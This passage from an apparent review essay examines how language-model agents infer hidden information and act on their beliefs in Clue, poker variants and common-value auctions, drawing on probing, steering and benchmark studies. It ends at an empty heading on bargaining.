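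It is also unclear which feature of the table helped. Ansell and Toney-Wails acknowledge that it may have been the shorter prompt, the explicit constraints or the better memory, and the line giving the solution is an obvious fourth candidate. Researchers could test this by removing only that line, or by having agents write their own tables. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different kind of planning agent. It compares a program that maintains explicit probabilities with a model that describes its uncertainty in ordinary language, to test whether any written record would be enough.

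In a game with fixed rules, software can work out the deductions reliably and with little computation, as it does for the card game Hanabi in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026). This is harder when the evidence is uncertain. Gao and colleagues gave role probabilities to Werewolf agents, but these rarely determined what the agents did. They think the probabilities are most valuable for letting researchers compare each action with an explicit belief.

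### Waiting after the table shows the answer

In Clue, that comparison showed a delay between when the software first showed a player a single solution and the accusation that ended the game. The table below gives the average delay in turns.

| Who had the table | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six players | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| Two of the six players | 18.0 | 15.3 |

A round is six turns, so players who had the answer passed up one or two chances to accuse in the first set of games and about three in the second. These numbers are rough because another player usually made the accusation that ended the game, and because Ansell and Toney-Wails define the delay in more than one way. Better evidence comes from their inspection of individual turns, which found agents still gathering information after the prompt had given them the solution.

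Waiting for certainty is usually a mistake in a race. Suppose an agent is 95% sure the table is right, and one more round would remove all doubt. Accusing now wins 95% of the time, so waiting makes sense only if a rival has less than a 5% chance of winning during that round. In the games where everybody had the table, 33 of the 36 players saw a single solution before the end, so the risk was surely higher than 5%.

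It is less clear that the agents failed to act on what they believed. The table was in the prompt, but the agents may not have accepted it, and GPT-4o-mini's continuing errors suggest that it did not always do so. Waiting shows a belief-action gap if the agent accepts the table, but is merely cautious if the agent doubts the table and is checking it. In either case, having the correct solution in the prompt was not enough to make the agents accuse promptly. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar problem using measurements inside models. Writing a model's own decoded belief into its prompt made its choices more sensitive to that belief but did not reliably raise its payoffs. Ansell and Toney-Wails did not instruct agents to accuse when the solution appeared, which would be the obvious next thing to try.

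Hesitating to accuse can also mislead other players. When every player had the table, the winning accusation came 7 to 19 turns after someone first suggested the full solution without being refuted. In the slower games, the suggester let at least one more turn pass without accusing. An onlooker who assumed perfect logic, as in van Ditmarsch's example, would have concluded that the suggester held one of the suggested cards, and would have ruled out the correct solution.

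### Why players without the table improved

In the mixed games, the four players without the table averaged 2.71 of 3 cards, compared with 0.81 in the games where nobody had it. Ansell and Toney-Wails say the players with the table may have made more informative suggestions, which helped everyone.

A simpler possibility is that the remaining players copied the winning accusation. After a player won, the software let the others continue until they had made their own accusations. Under Hasbro's rules, players say their accusations aloud. Ansell and Toney-Wails specify that the cards stayed hidden after a win, but not whether the software showed the winning accusation to the other players.

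Copying would explain the scores well. In games where no player had a table, nobody found the solution, so there was nothing to copy. In mixed games, players without the table did as well as those with it, who averaged 2.67. GPT-4o-mini scored higher without the table (89% of cards correct) than with it (78%), which would be odd if the table were the main source of the improvement.

But copying a winner can't explain everything, because a GPT-4o-mini player without the table finished first in four of the six mixed games. The ranking puts correct accusations first, then orders them from earliest to latest, so these players presumably had no earlier correct accusation to copy. Something must have helped them before anyone had won, perhaps better suggestions, as the researchers propose. In these games, a public suggestion of the full solution went unrefuted between turns 13 and 35, at least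 seven turns before the winning accusation. A player could have taken it as the answer without being able to prove it. The researchers also list agents' written reasoning among the public events that update the table. If other players could read that reasoning, some may have learned the table's conclusions directly from it.

Better suggestions probably explain part of this result, but it is too early to conclude that they explain all of it. Counting only the accusations made before the first correct one would help settle this, and the existing game logs should contain enough data for that count.

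### Stronger models

Each condition in the September study had only six games, and the six players in a game share the same deal and history, so 36 accusations provide much less evidence than 36 independent trials would. The difference between 0 and 34 full solutions is large enough to be convincing anyway, but smaller differences may not be. Standard agents without the table found four full solutions in six games in March and none in six games in September, but the September games also had a shorter limit, 20 rounds instead of 30.

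Both models were also small and cheap for their time, and there seem to be no published Clue games between leading models of 2026. The closest test of pure elimination is *cbs bench*, from November 2025, which uses puzzles with 20 people who are each innocent or criminal. New clues appear as the player identifies people correctly, and the software rejects any move that doesn't follow logically from the clues so far. GPT-5 Pro was nearly perfect and beat human solvers, while the other models struggled. The strongest current models would therefore probably have little difficulty narrowing "White, Kitchen or Rope" to "White". But these puzzles have only one player, so they don't test whether a model can keep track of five rivals' passes over a long game.

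Not all stronger models are reluctant to commit to an answer. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) tested 12 models on a one-player version of Eleusis, a card game in which the player works out a secret rule by seeing which cards the game accepts. The player loses one point for each turn of delay and two for each wrong guess. GPT-5.2, with high reasoning effort, waited an average of 3.5 turns after finding the right rule and made 0.28 wrong guesses per round. Most of the others waited about a turn or less and lost more points by guessing too early. When models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Waiting is easier to justify in Eleusis than in Clue, because a rule that fits every card so far can still be wrong.

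## Bets and folds in poker

The meaning of a bet or a fold in poker depends on the player's strategy, whereas a pass in Clue means the same thing whoever makes it.

### The cards and the betting

Kuhn poker illustrates the difference between a posterior based only on the cards and one that also uses the betting. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in a chip and take a card, and the first player then either bets another chip or checks (declines to bet). If the second player holds the queen, the probability that the first player holds the king, based only on the cards, is 50% whether that player bets or checks.

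To calculate the posterior that also uses the betting, one usually assumes that the players are in equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone. But Kuhn poker has many equilibria. In each, the first player bets with the jack at some rate from 0 to 1/3, and with the king three times as often.

| Bets with a jack | Bets with a king | Chance of a king after a bet | Chance of a king after a check |
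| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Never | No bets occur | 50% |
| 1 time in 6 | 1 time in 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 1 time in 3 | Always | 75% | 0% |

A bet reveals the same information about the rival's card wherever it occurs, but how much a check reveals depends on the rival's strategy, and ranges from nothing to certainty that the rival holds the jack. Anyone who grades a model's belief after a check therefore has to choose a strategy for the rival first, and a model that assumed a different but equally sound strategy would lose marks.

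With three players, a fold is also evidence about the player who stays in. Suppose the cards run from 1 to 20 and the observer holds the 10. Each rival has a 10/19 (53%) chance of holding a higher card. If one rival folds, and would do so only with a 5 or lower, the other's chance rises to 10/18 (56%). A player who missed this small change would rarely lose much.

### Stated beliefs that fit neither posterior

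Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B during two-player poker. They compared each belief with a posterior based only on the cards and with one that also used the opponent's actions. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 (with base-2 logarithms). The beliefs were closer to the cards-only posterior by 0.014 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.017).

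The interval excludes zero, so the difference is probably real, but it is tiny. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the two posteriors were, since the difference can't exceed that distance. Even a model that ignored every bet would show only a small difference against an opponent whose bets depended little on its cards.

Another figure suggests that Llama was far from both posteriors. Llama gave "trash" hands a 17% chance, while the Bayesian calculation gave them 66%. If hands are sorted only into trash and everything else, these beliefs are about 0.43 apart on the same scale, 30 times the headline difference. So Llama doesn't seem to have simply worked out the cards correctly and then ignored the betting.

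Llama's updates were also 3 to 6 times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). Ilanyan and Jain call this "belief inertia", but the term only partly fits, because the model did change its beliefs, by about the same amount whether the opponent's action was strong or weak evidence.

The strategy that the benchmark assumes for the opponent seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 66% and 17%. The posterior that uses actions depends on that strategy, and a model that expected its opponent to fold most weak hands could defend a low figure for trash. But moving from 66% to 17% would require the actions to be over nine times stronger as evidence against trash than the benchmark assumed. A smaller discrepancy might well come from the assumed strategy.

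Kingston and colleagues found a similar problem in three smaller models from 2024. They compared the models' stated beliefs with the posterior for a near-optimal opponent, using total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Across five games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, the models' average distances were 0.25 to 0.29. That is closer than a player that gave every possibility the same probability (about 0.34), but farther than one that never updated its starting probabilities (0.17 to 0.23).

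This doesn't prove that the updates caused the problem, because the models may have started with the wrong probabilities. Adding summaries and transcripts of earlier hands increased the distance, from 0.25 to 0.30 for Qwen2.5-14B. Some of that increase could reflect learning, since several opponents did not play the near-optimal strategy. However, the prompt asking for the models' beliefs told them to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit.

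### What probes find

Asking a model for its beliefs may underestimate what it has worked out, which is why Sobotka and colleagues also applied linear probes to its internal activity just before it chose a move. The hidden facts differed between their three kinds of game:

- In the repeated games, two players choose A or B at the same time and a table (or matrix) gives the payoffs. The hidden facts were the opponent's strategy or type, and in some tests the equilibrium.
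- In the enlarged Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting, the hidden fact was a rival's card.
- In The Chameleon, the hidden facts were the secret word and the impostor's identity.

The probes outperformed the stated beliefs on every task except the secret word. For that task, the researchers could not train an ordinary probe, so they compared the model's activity with its own representations of the candidate words. The exception is probably due to this weaker method.

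The comparison slightly favors the probes over the stated beliefs. The poker probes learned from about 1,300 hands in which the researchers supplied the rival's card, while the model had to answer without any such training. A probe might learn that big bets go with high cards, using only the model's record of the bets. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by training an equally simple predictor on the visible moves and payoffs. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to counting moves, but was near chance for the opponent's type and for the equilibrium. Llama had therefore evidently computed some of the information about those two itself. The poker result is less secure because they ran this check only on the matrix games.

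Accuracy fell when the model had to chain inferences. In the simplest version, the prompt described two possible opponents, such as one that plays A 28% of the time and one that plays it 63%, and the model had to match the opponent's record to one of them. The probes for the larger models were right over 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a harder version, each possible opponent had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, and accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest, the prompt gave only each possible opponent's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each would play before checking the record. Accuracy there was no better, and sometimes close to chance.

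These versions differ in more than the number of steps, so it is hard to say how much of the decline comes from each extra step. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, which makes it less likely that the answer was present in a form the linear probe couldn't detect. Interpreting a bet in poker takes a similar series of steps, since the agent has to infer the rival's strategy from the bet and then the card from the strategy.

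Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit Llama's weaker memory of the middle rounds by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again at the end. That is possible, but a move that is easy to decode does not necessarily affect the model's choice more.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when the types had separate strategies for red and blue rounds than in the simplest version. The extra strategies gave the two models more ways to tell the types apart, and both models could work through the steps in writing. GPT-5.4 mini, which had to answer directly, did worse, as the open-weight models had.

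### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

A belief can be inaccurate because it started in the wrong place or because the model updated it badly. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) looks only at the updates. For two possibilities, z and z′, such as two opponent types or two cards, it compares

observed update = log [b(z) / b(z′)] after the move − log [b(z) / b(z′)] before it

expected update = log [P(move | z) / P(move | z′)]

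where b is the model's belief. The BCC is the correlation between the observed and expected updates across many games at the same turn. Suppose the opponent with the 28% and 63% types plays A. The expected update towards the 63% type is log(0.63/0.28), or about 0.81, which would take a belief from 50% to 69%.

The BCC is a correlation, so it does not depend on the overall size of the updates. A model that always moved its log-odds a tenth as far as it should, or five times as far, would still score a perfect 1. The slope described earlier measures that size.

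The expected update in poker depends on how often the rival would make the same bet with each possible card. Sobotka and colleagues measured this by giving the betting model each of the 20 cards in turn and recording how likely it was to make that bet. This is better than assuming an equilibrium that no language model plays, but it means grading the observer against a strategy the observer has had little chance to learn.

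In the early rounds, the internal beliefs had a much higher BCC than the stated beliefs, but the BCC of both declined. For internal beliefs, it fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. For the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it declined more slowly in the matrix games.

Some of this decline may come from beliefs approaching certainty. The same play of A that raises a belief from 50% to 69% would raise one from 93% to only 97%. A model that rounds its probabilities, or a probe that is slightly off near the extremes, could easily miss a change that small. But a decline by turn 3 of a poker hand is hard to explain this way, since three bets are seldom enough to show which of 20 cards a player holds.

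### Whether the two studies agree

Ilanyan and Jain found updates that were too large, while Sobotka and colleagues found updates that became too small. Both studied Llama 3.1 70B, so this looks like a contradiction, but the studies measured size in different ways. The slope depends on the correlation as well as on how widely the updates vary:

slope = correlation × (spread of observed updates / spread of expected updates)

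If "3 to 6 times too large" describes this spread, a correlation of 0.06 gives a slope of 0.18 to 0.36. The updates in the poker study would then be too large and still have a slope well below 1, because most of the movement was unrelated to the evidence.

The studies also measured different kinds of belief. Ilanyan and Jain asked the model for its beliefs, while Sobotka and colleagues found the slope near 1 by probing its internal beliefs in the early rounds of a much simpler game. In those rounds, the model's stated beliefs tracked the evidence less well than its internal ones, which fits the poker result. Both studies therefore seem to show a weak link between Llama's stated beliefs and the evidence, but they may still disagree on whether its updates shrink over time or stay about the same size. Plotting the poker beliefs separately for each betting round would help settle this.

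If a model reliably moves its beliefs half as far as it should, software can correct them by doubling each update. But rescaling can't help when the correlation is 0.06, because multiplying every update by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged.

### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the beliefs they decoded affected the models' choices. They used steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the model's internal activity. In poker, for example, they steered the model towards believing that its rival held a higher card, then checked whether its choices moved closer to those it made when the rival really did hold one.

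In the matrix games, steering moved the models' choices in the right direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, it did so in about 50% of trials. The poker comparison is imperfect because a rival that actually holds a high card also bets differently, and the model can respond to those bets directly. Still, the results suggest that the decoded beliefs have a small influence on choices.

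Acting on the decoded belief would have raised payoffs in 95% of matrix games, but that figure counts any gain, however small. Because the comparison used the model's full set of action probabilities, a model that gave the right action a 98% chance would still count as improvable. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion using only the model's most likely action, but the size of the loss is more informative than the number of games. Llama's own play covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded belief would have captured 96% of the improvement still available.

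Part of the loss came from how the moves were labelled rather than from strategy. Llama often gave the best reply a probability above 90% when it was called A, but usually a much lower one when it was called B. When the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still favoured A. GPT-5.4 mini had a similar bias towards B, while written reasoning mostly removed the bias in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test that always gave the best move the same label could therefore make a model look much better or worse than it is.

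A probe may decode information that the model never uses, and it would then be odd to say that the model believes one thing and does another. The results can also depend heavily on the choice of probe. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on simulated poker hands. A linear probe identified the category of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, while a more flexible probe was right 98% of the time. They also recovered an estimate of the player's chance of winning, but less accurately (a correlation of 0.59).

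Sobotka and colleagues reply that they define an internal belief as the most accurate information a linear probe can recover, whether or not the model uses it. They call a failure to use it a belief-action gap. They add that the parts of the model that read its internal activity begin with a linear step, so those parts can use this information. The payoff comparison also doesn't depend on the probe having found what drives the choice, and they found the same gap with stated beliefs, which need no probe.

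This reply is convincing for the claim that the models had enough information to play better, but less so for the claim that they held a belief in the ordinary sense and acted against it. The results for stated beliefs are stronger evidence for the second claim, because the model gave the answer itself. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) takes a similar approach to medical diagnosis. It asks a model for both a probability and a decision, then tests whether any rational agent making those decisions could believe the stated probabilities.

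In the smaller models that Kingston and colleagues tested, even stated beliefs were only weakly linked to actions. Where the action responded to the state of the game, Qwen2.5-14B chose a best reply to its stated belief 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral-Nemo 12B did so 17 points more often, and OLMo-2-13B did so 4 points less often. However, the action and belief prompts described the opponent differently, which may explain some of the mismatch.

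The link between a model's belief about its opponent and its choice of move seems to be closer when the model reasons in writing. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from 2025, as it played 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma against five kinds of opponent. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured its belief about which opponent it faced and which move it favoured. For every kind of opponent, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the favoured move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in the belief. When the opponent always defected, the belief typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning, while the choice of move settled only at the end.

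But a close link also makes a wrong belief more harmful. The model often mistook tit-for-tat, a player that copies its rival's last move, for one that always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had reached the right one earlier and dropped it. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and the two opponents look the same after both players have defected for ten rounds, so dropping the right answer was not always a mistake in reasoning.

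### Giving the agent a model of its opponent

A scaffold can do some of the inference for the agent. The traditional method starts with a library of strategies that the opponent might be using. After every hand, the software updates the probability of each strategy and chooses a reply to the resulting mixture. Hidden cards limit this method because different strategies can produce the same observable play. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) shows that, in such cases, one such estimator is guaranteed only to find a strategy that matches the opponent's observable play, and only if the learner explores enough.

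Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give a language model a simpler version. Their scaffold keeps probabilities over a set of playing styles, combining the whole history with a window of recent games:

belief = α × (belief from all games) + (1 − α) × (belief from recent games)

A larger α makes the estimate steadier, and a smaller one makes it adjust faster when the opponent changes style. The scaffold also gives the agent an equilibrium strategy as a starting point and suggestions about what it may have overlooked in similar past situations. The scaffold was built partly because a model left to reason freely was inconsistent. In one Leduc poker situation, its estimates of the probability of the opponent's move ranged from 10% to 90%.

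The table shows the average payoff per game against six opponents with fixed styles, over 360 games for each entry.

| Agent | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel (a bidding game) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| With the opponent belief | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| With the equilibrium strategy | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| Full SAGE scaffold | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |

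The opponent belief helped most in Goofspiel and not at all in Liar's Dice. Opponents who never change style are also the easiest to learn about. In direct matches at Leduc poker, the full scaffold lost almost 3 chips per game to the version that had only the equilibrium strategy, and won 8% of 60 games. This might be because adapting to an opponent gives up some of the safety of equilibrium play. With only 60 games per match, though, many of the smaller differences could be due to luck.

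Stronger models have played Texas hold'em, where each player has two private cards and shares five more that the dealer reveals in stages. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), models played 5,000 hands each against a superhuman poker program. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, while GPT-4 lost 136. A player who folded every hand would have lost about 65.

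Provost and colleagues report that the models did not seem to consider the range of hands that they and their opponents might hold. If so, the models failed to use the betting as evidence, but Provost and colleagues based this finding on the models' explanations and play and did not measure their beliefs. The models also made more basic mistakes. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards about 2% of the time, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits.

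In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) built a scaffold that turns the betting into advice about the opponent's likely cards. Human experts wrote guidance for about 60 betting patterns. For example, if the agent bets on two successive stages and the opponent calls both times and then checks, the advice is that the opponent probably lacks a very strong hand, because it would have raised earlier with one. The table gives losses to the same poker program, in big blinds per 100 hands, with the reported uncertainty.

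| Model | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 ± 2.5 | 5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 ± 4.4 | 8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 ± 2.8 | 8.7 ± 6.4 |

The improvement is large, but it can't all be credited to better inference about the opponent, because the scaffold also classifies the agent's own hand, supplies tables for the opening bets and removes poor actions from the available options. Its advice describes how a sound player would bet, so it doesn't learn about the individual opponent. The tool in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) goes further and lets the model query a solver for an equilibrium action, which largely removes the need to infer anything from the betting.

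There seem to be no published poker results for the leading models of late 2026. The best data for testing whether a model learns about a particular opponent come from ten slightly older models. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 900,000 hands of two-player hold'em in blocks of 100. The models saw the full history of their block, and the software revealed both players' cards after every hand, even when someone had folded. A model could therefore see which cards its opponent had held each time it bet or folded earlier in the block.

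GPT-5.2 won the most, at 47 big blinds per 100 hands, and had a winning record against all nine opponents. That win rate is averaged over whole blocks, so a model that played well from the first hand and learned nothing could get the same score. Comparing early and late hands would not settle whether it learned, because both players may be adapting. A better test would be to replay the later hands with the history removed and measure how much each model's bets, folds and winnings change.

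## Rival bids and the winner's curse in auctions

In some auctions, a rival's bid is evidence about what the item is worth to every bidder, much as a bet in poker is evidence about a rival's cards.

When companies bid for the right to drill for oil, the oil is worth about the same to all of them, but each has only an estimate of how much is there. Economists call this a common-value auction. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to it, regardless of what rivals know. Most experiments with language model bidders use private values, so they provide little evidence about how well the models infer an item's value from rivals' bids.

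### Why winners overpay

Suppose an item is worth 100, and each bidder's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 90 to 110. Any one estimate is right on average. But if everyone bids their estimate, the winner is whoever made the highest one, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. With n bidders and estimates within ε of the true value,

average error of the highest estimate = ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

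The highest of four estimates is therefore too high by 10 × 3/5 = 6 on average, and the highest of seven by 10 × 6/8 = 7.5. In a sealed first-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid and the winner pays its own bid. If all bidders bid their estimates, the winner would lose 6 or 7.5 on average, a loss known as the winner's curse. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the second-highest bid. The second-highest estimate is too high by an average of 2 with four bidders and 5 with seven, so the winner would lose less.

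To avoid the curse, a bidder has to assume when bidding that everyone else's estimate is lower than its own, since that will be true if it wins. With four bidders, it should subtract 6 from its estimate to find what the item would be worth if it won, then bid less than that to leave some profit.

### Cursed equilibrium

The economists Eyster and Rabin proposed a theory of this mistake, cursed equilibrium, in 2005. Its players know how often others take each action but underrate the link between those actions and what the others know. A parameter χ (the Greek letter chi) sets the size of the mistake:

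perceived value = (1 − χ) × (value with the link) + χ × (value without the link)

Players infer correctly from others' actions at χ = 0 and treat those actions as unrelated to others' information at χ = 1. In the earlier example of a player deciding whether to enter a market, entry was worth −1/2 when the player accounted for this relationship and +1/4 when the player ignored it. A partly cursed player values entry at −1/2 + 3χ/4, so it enters if χ is above 2/3.

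Cohen and Li object that the theory combines two assumptions that rarely hold together. Players with enough experience to know how others behave should have noticed that they keep losing money. Newcomers are the most likely to make the mistake, but they have had little chance to learn how others behave. Eyster and Rabin anticipated this objection and suggested that players might get only partial feedback. Cohen and Li reply that this defense works for experienced players, but many of the decisions the theory tries to explain, such as a company takeover, happen only once.

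Their revision, cursed rationalizability, keeps the mistake but drops the assumption that players have correct beliefs about how others behave. It starts with every possible action, removes any that a cursed player would not choose under any belief about the others' remaining actions, and repeats this until no more can be removed. This seems a better fit for language model agents, which often enter an auction with no record of how the other bidders behave.

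Cohen and Li apply the revision to a laboratory auction with two bidders and a second-price rule. Each bidder saw one number between 1 and 4, and the item was worth the sum of the two numbers. A fully cursed bidder with the number x assumes that the other number is average, and bids x + 2.5. In the standard equilibrium, bidders bid 2x, because a small change in a bid matters only when the two bids are nearly equal, and then the rival's number is also about x. Inexperienced people bid about 1.13x + 2.64, close to the cursed prediction, while experienced people bid slightly closer to the equilibrium. To predict bids precisely in this auction, the revision also has to assume that players at first consider every opposing bid possible. Cursed equilibrium predicts the same bids, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two theories, but it suggests that the mistake doesn't depend on knowing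 how others behave.

A cursed bidder in this auction bids too much when its number x is low (3.5 instead of 2 when x is 1) but too little when x is high (6.5 instead of 8 when x is 4). A test only for overpayment would miss some cursed bidding.

People find the winner's curse hard to avoid in the laboratory. It persists even with high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only in bidders with a great deal of practice. In one experiment, construction managers who bid for contracts professionally did no better than students. Part of the difficulty has nothing to do with other people. When researchers replaced the rival with a card that the bidder turned over, people still overbid, but they mostly stopped when a simpler version presented the decision as a choice between lotteries.

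### Language models in sealed auctions

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran common-value auctions in which every bidder was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that does not write out extended reasoning. The table shows the winner's average profit and how often the winner profited.

| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners with a profit | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners with a profit |
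| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | +1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | +0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

Like people, GPT-4o did worse with more bidders and better under the second-price rule. We would expect both patterns from bidders who don't fully correct for what they can infer from winning.

However, GPT-4o may also have made the more basic mistake of bidding more than the item could be worth. In the main common-value setting that Shah and colleagues used, the item is worth between 20 and 29, and each estimate can be up to 20 too high or too low. A fully cursed bidder ignores only what its rivals know, so if it knew this range, it would never bid above 29. Since the average value is 24.5, it would lose at most about 4.5 on average. GPT-4o lost more than 5 on average with six and seven bidders, so if the auctions in the table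 used the same range, it very likely sometimes paid more than 29. It did discount its estimates, though, since bidding them unchanged would have lost 12 on average with four bidders and 15 with seven.

Shah and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3-8B, with three bidders per auction. All five models, including GPT-4o, were further from the theoretical benchmark in first-price common-value auctions than in second-price ones. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025, did best, with average deviations of 30% in first-price auctions and 15% in second-price ones, compared with 60% and 41% for GPT-4o. But in private-value auctions with the same two payment rules, GPT-5-mini was within 0.2% of the benchmark.

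The contrast is large, although the percentages are not strictly comparable because the common-value benchmark works differently, and each of GPT-5-mini's common-value results is based on only 30 data points. GPT-5-mini could evidently work out how much to bid when it knew the item's value, but not when it had to estimate the value by considering what winning would reveal. The deviations don't show whether bids were too high or too low, so they are weaker evidence of the winner's curse than GPT-4o's losses.

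Models' explanations of their bids might show whether they consider rivals. In *InfoBid*, Yin (2025) asked GPT-4o bidders in ten-bidder auctions to explain their bids, and the explanations did not explicitly consider rivals' values or strategies. These were second-price auctions with private values, where a bidder who knows its own value should bid it whatever the others do, so the omission does not necessarily indicate cursed reasoning. Yin acknowledges that it could reflect either good reasoning or a failure to notice the competition, and suggests trying first-price auctions. Common-value auctions would be an even better test, because ignoring rivals is a mistake there under either payment rule.

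### Withdrawals in open auctions

Before bidding in a sealed auction, a bidder has to imagine winning and work out what it would mean. In an open (or English) auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and the remaining bidders can learn from each withdrawal as it happens.

Suppose three bidders estimate an item's value at 93, 102 and 107, and each estimate is within 10 of the true value. Suppose also that the first bidder to leave does so when the price reaches its estimate.

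1. The bidder with 107 knows from its own estimate that the item is worth between 97 and 117.
2. The first withdrawal, at 93, shows that the item is worth no more than 103.
3. The remaining range is 97 to 103, so the bidder with 107 should lower its estimate to 100.
4. The bidder with 102 can narrow the range to between 92 and 103 in the same way, and should leave at 97.5.

The winner then pays 97.5 for an item worth 100 on average. If both bidders had ignored the withdrawal, the one with 102 would have stayed in until the price reached 102, and the winner would have lost 2 on average.

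*Winner's bliss* (2026) studies this kind of inference mathematically. It gives conditions under which the item goes to the bidder who values it most and no bidder would regret its strategy, even after learning everyone's private information.

Open auctions may be easier for people because, as Cohen and Li suggest, people are probably less cursed about events they can see than about hypothetical ones. It is unknown whether this is true of language models, since nobody appears to have published a test of any language model in an open common-value auction.

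The closest experiments use private values. Shah and colleagues ran two versions of the open auction, one in which the prompt listed how many bidders had left at each price and one in which it didn't. GPT-4o's average deviation was 0.8% with the information and 0.5% without it. Withdrawals give no information about a bidder's own value in these auctions, so GPT-4o was right to bid almost the same way in both. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), bidders choose at each price whether to stay, but nobody tells them when others leave.

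Model bidders respond to rules about when rivals can react. In simulated eBay auctions, Shah and colleagues found that the winner made its last increase in the final scheduled period in 63% of auctions with a fixed closing time, but in only 7% when a late bid that changed the leader extended the auction. With a fixed closing time, bidding late gives rivals less time to respond. But each bidder had its own private value for the item, so the results don't show whether bidders learned anything about the item from each other.

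The missing experiment could use the three bidders above. In a common-value auction, researchers would give an agent an estimate of 107 and ask for the highest price it would pay, before and after a rival leaves at 93. They would then repeat the test in a private-value auction where the item is worth 107 to the agent. The agent should lower its price only in the common-value auction. If it lowered its price in both, it would just be following its rival.

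### Learning from lost bids

Bidders can also learn from losing a sealed auction, especially if they meet the same rivals again. Shah and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full list of bids and its own profits from earlier rounds of private-value auctions. In first-price auctions, such a list shows how far below their values rivals tend to bid. GPT-4o's average deviation from equilibrium was 25% in both the first five and the last five of 15 rounds. It may still have learned something, because the best reply to rivals who don't bid at equilibrium can itself differ from the equilibrium bid.

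Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, tested newer models on a harder version of this problem. They used 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as merchants competing with three rule-based rivals for 24 customers. In each round, every merchant offered each customer a product at a price. Each customer chose the best deal, and all the merchants saw the winning product and price but not the losing offers.

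Suppose an agent offers product A for $84 and loses to product B at $80. The customer may value A more than B, but by at most $4. If the agent cuts its price to $79 and loses again to the same offer, the customer must value B at least $1 more than A. Offering something like B would then be better than cutting the price again.

Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers changed their preferences without warning. The agents mentioned the resulting losses in their notes within a few rounds, but some settled on one new explanation and kept making small changes within it. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the agents noticed the losses but had difficulty revising their beliefs. They base this on the notes, which are weaker evidence than a direct measure of beliefs. However, the win rates show large differences in recovery. By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro's win rate with the customers who had changed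 was 3 percentage points above its level before the change, while Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 points below and GPT-5.3 was 19 points below.

Thompson sampling, a simple learning algorithm, earned more than six of the 11 models did at their default settings, even though it used only whether each bid won or lost and the models also saw the winning offers. Those six models therefore seem to have made poor use of what they saw, although they may also have set prices badly for other reasons. The best models recovered from the change in 5 to 10 rounds, while the algorithm took about 30.

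Winning too often can also mean that a price is too low. When GPT-5.4 used more reasoning, the profit it missed by losing winnable customers fell from $7,703 to $1,570, but the profit it missed by undercharging rose from $3,054 to $5,058. Even the most efficient agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, earned only 32% of what it could have earned with full knowledge of customers' preferences and rivals' offers.

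### Rejected offers in bargaining

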